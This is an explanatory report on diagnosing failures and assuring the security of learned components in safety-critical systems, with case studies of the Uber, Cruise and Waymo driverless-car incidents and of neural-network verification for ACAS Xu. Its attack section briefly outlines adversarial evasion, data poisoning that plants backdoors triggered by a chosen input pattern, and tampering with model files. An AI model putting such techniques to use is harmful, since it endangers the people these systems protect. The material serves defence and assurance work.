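# Diagnosing failures and assuring security of machine learning in safety-critical systems

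## How learned components fail, and why a test score does not settle safety

Machine learning makes software by fitting a model to data. To build a model that recognises pedestrians, programmers collect thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing out rules, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings until its answers mostly match the labels. Such models now help to drive cars, guide aircraft, monitor water plants, forecast electricity demand and raise alarms in hospitals. In these settings, the model is a learned component of a larger system that also includes sensors, motors, conventional programs and people.

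These larger systems are safety-critical, meaning their failure can kill or injure people or do serious physical damage. Engineers who build them have to find out why a learned component failed and stop attackers from making it fail. The organisations that buy them have to judge that work from outside, often with little evidence except the seller's accuracy figure. Accuracy is a poor guide to safety, partly because of how engineers establish that a system is safe and partly because of simple arithmetic.

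### The engineering routine and the missing specification

In engineering, a system is safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies review, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Society sets the tolerable level, and sets it differently for a passenger jet than for the same aircraft in military service.

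Engineers designing a robot arm to lift metal castings in a factory where people also work begin with hazard analysis. They look for everything that could go wrong, such as the arm swinging while someone is within reach, and estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is. They then choose safeguards and write a requirement for each, such as that the arm must stop within 0.3 seconds when anyone breaks a beam of light around its work area. Designers build to that requirement and often duplicate parts so that one failed sensor does not disable the stop. Testers then check each part against its requirement and the whole system against its purpose. Worse hazards require stricter treatment, graded by safety integrity levels from 1 (traffic lights, for example) to 4 (computerised flight controls). This process has a strong record. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person who flew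 every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

Now suppose the factory replaces the light beam with a camera and a learned component that recognises people. The requirement is to stop for a person, but nobody can define "person" in terms of pixels, so the training pictures have to serve as the specification. The National Academies committee points out that this specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect a picture for every possible input. This makes the later steps of the routine harder. Testers have only more pictures to check against, instead of a document. Reviewers cannot read millions of numerical settings for mistakes as they would read a program. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software has a stated property, so far covers only narrow properties and does not scale to large networks.

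The committee contrasts the 5% error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards contemplate for critical subsystems. The two rates measure different things, since most wrong answers about a picture hurt nobody. But a camera that takes ten pictures a second and errs on 5% of them produces 1,800 errors an hour, and something else in the system has to keep them from causing harm. The committee therefore advises that a machine act cautiously when its perception is uncertain, for example by slowing down, leaving more room or looking again.

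Many current standards do not address machine learning directly, and some forbid certain uses of it. ISO/IEC is preparing a new series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and the comment period on the committee draft of its third part closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, says the scope covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system.

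### Four sources of failure

A learned component makes mistakes, called ordinary error, even on inputs much like its training data. Training lowers the average error, most easily by improving performance on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Annotators mislabel pictures, and fog or distance makes some objects unrecognisable. A model can also learn to rely on a coincidence. The National Academies committee mentions a classifier for bears and dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. In the factory, the component might miss a worker crouching beside a pallet on a normal day, in normal light.

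Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data that the component meets in use. It can arise because the training set left out some of the intended conditions, because engineers generated the training data in a simulator that differs from the real world, or because once-rare cases have become common. Engineers call the shift drift when it builds up gradually and performance falls with it. In an example from the National Academies report, a learned controller for racing drones beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the human pilots won easily after a small change to the track. The controller had not malfunctioned, and it would still have scored as well as before on the original track.

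Deliberate attacks differ from both because an opponent chooses the inputs. A detector that errs on one picture in 10,000 gives no protection against someone who can find that picture and show it every time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the American standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by their stage and by what the attacker controls. In evasion, the attacker alters the inputs of a finished model. In 2018, for example, researchers put stickers on stop signs, and a vision model classified the signs as speed limit signs. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. An attacker may also change the model's parameters, or the source code and software libraries around it.

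Defences against these attacks are mostly empirical. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, so a new technique may defeat a defence that works today. The National Academies committee found that accuracy on RobustBench, a benchmark for image classifiers under attack, had not risen much above 70%. The NIST taxonomy leaves out conventional computer intrusion, but a plant operator cannot ignore it, because someone who breaks into the control computer can replace the model file without knowing anything about machine learning.

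The remaining source of failure is faulty integration, where the learned component itself may be entirely right. For example, the camera may recognise a worker, but the message is delayed in a queue for half a second and the robot arm moves before it arrives. Or the component may report a 60% chance that a person is present, while the controller treats anything under 80% as empty floor. Such probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that events given a 99% chance occur 99% of the time. Integration also includes the people who supervise the system, and the committee cites studies in which human monitoring broke down as tasks grew more complex and each person had more robots to supervise.

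### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Detection means noticing that the component is failing, preferably before an accident. Diagnosis means establishing which part failed, under what conditions and why, well enough to correct it. Repair means correcting the failure and providing evidence that the correction worked. If the arm strikes someone, any of the four sources could be the cause, and each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

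| Source | Finding that would point to it | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The detector misses crouching people at the same rate in the original test pictures | More examples of that posture, better labels or a better camera |
| Distribution shift | Misses began when the factory introduced new overalls | Fresh data and retraining, with tighter limits on use in the meantime |
| Attack | The model file differs from the supplier's copy, or someone tampered with the scene or the training data | Closing the access, restoring a clean model, retraining on checked data |
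| Faulty integration | The log contains a correct detection, yet the arm kept moving | A change to timing, thresholds or the controller |

Retraining, the usual response to a bad output, does not fix a late message, and it can reproduce a backdoor if the poisoned pictures are still in the data. It may not help with ordinary errors either. Engineers can check by plotting accuracy against the amount of training data. If the curve is still rising, more data should help, but if it is flat, the problem is more likely in the sensor or the labels. Because nobody can find the cause of an error by reading the model's settings, engineers often have to run experiments. For example, an engineer who suspects that the detector relies on the colour of the floor can change that colour in the pictures and see whether the detector's answers change.

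A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the component is in use, can flag inputs that look unlike the training data. But a network learns only the features that its training task required, so the monitor will miss a new kind of object that differs in some way that never varied during training. The National Academies committee concludes that engineers cannot verify before deployment whether their data covered all the variation that matters. It therefore wants operators to continually detect and characterise novelties, collect data and retrain.

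Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make conventional software, and that only a long run without failure restores confidence after a fix. Retraining seems even harder to trust than a patch, because it can change the model's answers to inputs unrelated to the original fault.

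### Rare hazards and false alarms

A hazard detector's recall is the share of hazards that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are hazards. Suppose a hazard occurs in 1 of every 10,000 readings, and a detector has 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate (the share of harmless readings that it flags). In a million readings, it flags 99 of the 100 hazards and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless readings, so its precision is about 1%.

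Precision = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

About one alarm in a hundred signals a real hazard. With one reading a minute, staff would get about fourteen false alarms a day and one real hazard a week.

Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 0.99%. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a device that never raises an alarm would be right on 99.99% of readings, compared with 99% for this detector.

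Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same figures for a medical test and then applied the reasoning to attacks on computers. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that the security officer would by then have stopped caring about alarms. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, and his claim about the officer's reaction was a judgement, but the arithmetic holds for any rare event. Low precision is easier to tolerate when each alarm calls for a glance at a screen than when it calls for an emergency shutdown of a plant.

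### The limits of testing

Proving that a component rarely fails is a different problem. If it fails with probability p in each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that a component with failure rate p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

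Showing with 95% confidence that a component fails at most once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails at most once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running in parallel. If one failure occurs during testing, the total required rises from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the maximum allowed failure rate.

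*Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to driverless cars. To show a death rate no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

The usual requirement for civil aircraft is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this is reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from just one of its many critical systems. They also consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure. The observer can give only even odds that the program will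 run for as long again, and so would have to watch it for a billion hours to give even odds of another billion without failure.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that a single unit meeting this target would run for 1,141,550 years on average before its first failure. They then tried extrapolating from the rate at which debugging improves a program. For one program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for components that seldom receive inputs and run quickly in tests, but this excludes flight control programs, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

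Computers have become much faster since then, and simulation can now supply far more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this shifts the limit, but one must then trust the simulator and the program that marks each answer right or wrong. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit; what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence. A fairer objection to the RAND calculation is that it ignores everything known about a car before its first mile. Strigini and colleagues have redone the analysis with that knowledge included. In a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini reported that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

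If anything, the 3/p rule understates how much testing learned components need. It assumes that the trials resemble actual use, which is no longer true under distribution shift, and that no attacker is choosing the inputs.

### The assurance case

No single test is enough to show that a system is safe or secure, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence in an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. When it concerns safety alone, it is usually called a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which a claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the robot arm, a bare three-level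 sketch might run as follows.

- **Claim:** in this hall, at this speed and under normal lighting, the risk that the arm injures a worker is below the tolerable level.
  - **Sub-claim:** the detector recognises people in the conditions of the hall.
    - Evidence: recall for each posture, type of clothing and light level, on pictures that a separate team collected.
  - **Sub-claim:** the system notices when conditions change, and the arm then slows or stops.
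    - Evidence: trials with unfamiliar objects and clothing; records from the monitor.
  - **Sub-claim:** an outsider cannot readily blind the detector or alter it.
    - Evidence: results of attempted attacks; checks on the origin of the data and the model file.
  - **Sub-claim:** a missed detection does not by itself lead to injury.
    - Evidence: measured stopping times; tests of a pressure-sensitive floor mat that stops the arm without the camera.

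A seller's accuracy figure would fit under the first sub-claim, and would fill only part of it.

Designers can reduce the testing needed to support a very low failure rate by adding a second sensor, such as the floor mat. Suppose the camera misses at most 1 approach in 1,000 and the mat at most 1 in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same approach at most once in 10 million. Testers can support the separate figures with about 3,000 and 30,000 trials, but testing the pair directly would take about 30 million. This calculation depends on independence. Butler and Finelli found no adequate grounds for assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. Two learned detectors trained on the same pictures would probably share the same gaps. Independence is more believable for the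 camera and mat because the mat senses weight instead of light, but a fault in their shared stop circuit would defeat both.

An assurance case can therefore be no better than its weakest assumption, and its main virtue is that it makes the assumptions easy for a critic to find. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this kind of argument, with evidence and reasoning behind each claim. Lee and colleagues point out that older safety cases usually described a design that stayed fixed after approval, while many AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier can update without notice. If the supplier updates the person detector, the factory's evidence will apply to a model that no longer controls the arm.

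## Driverless car crashes: working out what failed

Driverless cars provide an unusually full public record of how people diagnose failures in systems with learned components. The cars record what their sensors detect and what their software computes from it, and public authorities publish some of what they learn from those records. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is the best documented case. After Cruise's crash in San Francisco in 2023, the dispute was as much about who had seen the evidence as about the car. Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 concern the last stage of diagnosis, checking whether a repair has worked.

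### Tempe, 2018: the last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

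The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software used them to detect each object, classify it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and predict its path. It based the prediction partly on a likely goal for the object's class (a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it) and also on the object's tracking history, meaning its recent positions.

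Uber played back the recorded data at the investigators' request, and the investigators used it to build a timeline. They also compared the car's movements in Uber's log with those in Volvo's control modules, and the two matched.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
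| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
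| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her tracking history. Although she had been crossing steadily, the software then treated her as a new object and usually assumed she was stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It did not predict that she would be even partly in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact.

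The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second while the car travelled about 60 feet. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, although the car did not alert her until the pause ended. Uber said it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. After the pause, the design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown before hitting the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

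The operator looked down towards the centre console six seconds before impact and kept looking there for five seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet Uber had installed for working with the system. The tablet's log contained no interaction at that time, and according to a video service's records, her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Four days later, at the same hour and under the same streetlights, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

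### What the software got wrong and what engineers had chosen

Classifying objects is a typical task for a learned component, and in the Tempe crash the software misclassified the pedestrian every time it detected her. The radar had detected her in good time, when she was 350 feet away. The misclassification led to her death mostly because of deliberate design choices. Engineers had decided that the software would erase an object's history when its label changed, assign no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and wait a second before braking in an emergency. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars shared frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

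A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car could have stopped even without classifying her correctly. Under Uber's braking limits, it needed about 140 feet to stop from 44.6 mph, and it was still about 160 feet away from her 2.6 seconds before impact. Software that misclassified her as a bicycle at that moment, but had kept a record of her steady sideways movement, might have braked just in time.

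Several of these choices look like failures of hazard analysis. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and their training covered such encounters, but the software was not designed to handle jaywalkers. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the crew from two people to one. It could not document how often managers checked the video from inside the cars. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

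The log shows the order and timing of the software's outputs, but not why the classification changed so often. To find out, engineers would have to vary the input and watch the classification, or use feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. A communication delay also prevented investigators from telling whether the gradual slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip, so a search for error messages alone would have found nothing.

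### Replay, simulation and fault injection

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded sensor data through the software again. If the same version makes the same mistakes, they can reproduce the fault and then swap in a changed component to see whether the output improves. But a replay is valid only until the changed software would have made the car move differently. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier, the car would be in a different place, and the recorded data would no longer match what its sensors would have picked up. From then on, engineers need a simulator to generate the scene.

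Counterfactual simulation reruns an event with something changed to estimate what would have happened. Volvo used it to test whether its own braking system would have prevented the Tempe crash. Its engineers made 20 versions of the woman's walk, with different speeds and crossing angles, and calculated when the system would have reacted. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

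This is good evidence that switching the system off removed real protection. But it doesn't mean she would have had an 85% chance of escape, because Volvo chose the versions to cover a range of possibilities without weighting them by likelihood. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors and a steady walk in a straight line, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the limit of the system's pedestrian function.

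Uber simulated the crash too, with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Because both classification and path prediction had changed, the simulation doesn't show how much each had contributed to the crash. To find out, an investigator would have to change one thing at a time, for example by keeping the old classifier and restoring only the tracking history. Uber's engineers also knew about this crash when they revised the software, so its success in this one scene is weak evidence that it would avoid hitting other pedestrians.

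In fault injection, engineers take a scene that the car handles well and insert a fault. For example, they could take a crossing where the car brakes properly, force the pedestrian's label to change every few tenths of a second, and check whether the car still brakes. If it doesn't, the planning software cannot cope with unstable labels, whatever makes them unstable. The test can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt, but it cannot establish that the same fault caused a particular crash or how often the fault will arise on the road.

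### San Francisco, 2023: a misjudged collision and an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph, as Smart Cities Dive reported. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

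Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Up to the first collision, between the other car and the pedestrian, the taxi had detected, classified and tracked both accurately, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Carrier Management (2024) lists three later errors from Exponent's analysis: the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It registered a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

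Pulling over after a light side impact is sensible because it clears the road, but it is dangerous when someone may be under the car. As in Tempe, a wrong estimate led to injury because of a design decision, in this case letting the car move after a collision without first confirming that nobody was trapped. An engineer could test this by injecting a false side-impact signal into simulated frontal collisions.

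Cruise tried to send regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging, but connection problems meant that only part of it got through, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not mentioned the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, criticised it for relying on a video to inform regulators instead of telling them the facts.

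The omission affected the diagnosis as well as trust. Without the last part of the sequence, for which Cruise's software was responsible, regulators would have been judging a car that hit a person whom another driver had just thrown in front of it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the company's chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations.

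*On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, which wrote the published review, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. The review quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. In the Uber investigation, the NTSB depended on the company for its main dataset, but it could check that dataset against data from Volvo's modules, the video service's records and a police re-enactment.

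Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use. These reports are useful only if they are complete. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate each one, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

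### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, regularly fixes defects through software recalls. It owns its cars, so nobody has to bring one to a garage. The company changes the software or restricts where the cars may go, and files a public report with NHTSA that describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy.

A company can file a recall report well after it has fixed the problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo reports 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo had corrected the software across its fleet by 26 December 2024, and decided on the recall the following May. The report's entry for the cause is "NR", for "not reported".

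A company can restrict where its cars drive sooner than it can fix their software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might have been too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and drove on. The failure was in the car's response, since it had perceived the water correctly. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company barred its cars that same day from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This restriction reduces the danger but does not fix the defect, and in May Waymo was still developing its final remedy.

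According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. Waymo stopped freeway trips, installed new software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one.

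On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV saw a pattern of "recurrent incursions" that earlier measures had not fixed. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

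*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and its remedy was still unfinished. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November. On this description, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, because an instruction should still apply when the person who gave it is briefly out of sight.

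The public record does not show whether the June repair failed at the November closures or whether the closures exposed a different fault. In the June recall, Waymo attributed the defect to misplaced priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone, and left the field for the cause empty. A report that a car drove into a construction zone could describe either fault, but the repairs differ. A car that does not recognise the zone needs better perception, while a car that recognises it and enters anyway to avoid something else needs a change in planning.

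### Testing whether a repair holds

A sound test of a repair starts with the scenes that failed, then moves to similar scenes that the engineers did not use when designing it. For a closed lane, they might vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the signs and the traffic alongside. They also need to rerun unrelated scenes to check that the repair has not broken behaviour that was correct before. They can then release the software to part of the fleet and count failures per closed lane encountered, since most miles contain no closure and a count per mile would obscure the result.

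Waymo's problem with school buses shows why the last step matters. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on. The company validated a correction and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. However, the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

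In December, Waymo tested its software on school buses in Austin. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district nonetheless reported another violation in January, bringing its total to 24. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal noted that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

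By the 3/p rule, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that a car illegally passes at most one stopped bus in 1,000. A few days of trials with real buses can reveal that a repair has failed, but they include too few encounters to establish a rate that low. Simulation can provide enough encounters, as long as its buses, children and traffic vary as real ones do.

### A good average and a repeated failure

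Waymo had a good safety record overall during the period when its cars were entering closed lanes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering roughly 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The two percentages differ partly because the studies covered different miles and counted different crashes.

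The average and the complaint can both be right because they measure different things. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays Waymo's figure of 841 fewer injury crashes. With an 82% reduction, that implies about 1,026 expected crashes and about 185 actual ones. If nobody was hurt in the 13 freeway incursions of April and May, as in the November events, they added nothing to the 185. Even if every one had caused an injury crash, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 81%. Because these incursions could change the figure so little, a regulator cannot use it to judge whether the cars handle closures safely.

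Averages also hide differences between cities. The insurance institute found that crash rates were 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

Unlike human drivers' mistakes, a fleet's mistakes can also come in groups. A distracted driver who enters a closed lane does not make the next driver more likely to do so, except perhaps by example. Waymo's cars run closely related software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse others, and seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May. An injury rate per mile from years in which no such group of errors caused serious harm is a poor guide to the risk that a future group will.

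Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so many of the recorded miles were driven by earlier versions of the system. This makes the average less reliable as a forecast, although it does not change how many crashes have been avoided so far. The same problem affects RAND's mileage calculation, which assumes a constant failure rate.

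At the end of November 2026, Waymo was still carrying passengers on city streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. It has not set a date for a decision.

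## Neural networks in aircraft: proof before flight and monitoring during it

Engineers found the faults in Uber's, Cruise's and Waymo's software mostly after cars had made mistakes on public roads. Aviation regulators expect much more of the evidence that a component is safe before it flies. Researchers have tried two ways of providing this evidence for neural networks. One is to prove mathematically, before flight, that a network cannot produce certain wrong outputs. The other is to check the network during flight and switch to a simpler system when its output looks unreliable. The standard example of the first is a collision-avoidance system for drones. A study from April 2026 tested the second on a camera system that finds the runway during landing. Both systems are experimental.

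### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu warns an unmanned aircraft about an intruder and advises it how to turn. Its designers originally calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the answers in a table. The table needs more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB.

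The system picks a network according to its previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values). The chosen network takes in the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

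A table has a finite number of entries, but a network gives an answer for every combination of distances, angles and speeds. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that such tests cannot rule out faults at the inputs between those tested, and they built a program that can.

### How a verifier covers every input

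A verifier is a program that checks whether a network has a stated property. The property specifies a region of inputs and the outputs allowed there, for example "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never 'clear of conflict'". The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that produces a forbidden output. If it finds one, engineers have a failure to study. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including those never tested.

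This is possible because the networks are built from simple parts. Each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a function called a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is therefore either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the verifier fixes which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, too many to check one by one.

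Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output y. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

1. Each hidden unit can reach at most 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove the property.
2. The verifier splits the problem. If the first unit is active, x is between 0 and 1 and the second unit outputs zero, so y = x and is at most 1.
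3. If the first unit is inactive, x is between −1 and 0, so y = −x and is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every x, so the property holds. The first bound failed because it allowed both units to reach 1 together, which no single input can cause.

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It starts from values that may violate some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one at a time, splitting a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds, and Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the case for all the others. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

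### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The table gives seven of them; the other three each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved all three.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" always scores below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| For a similar intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
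| For an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| With large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

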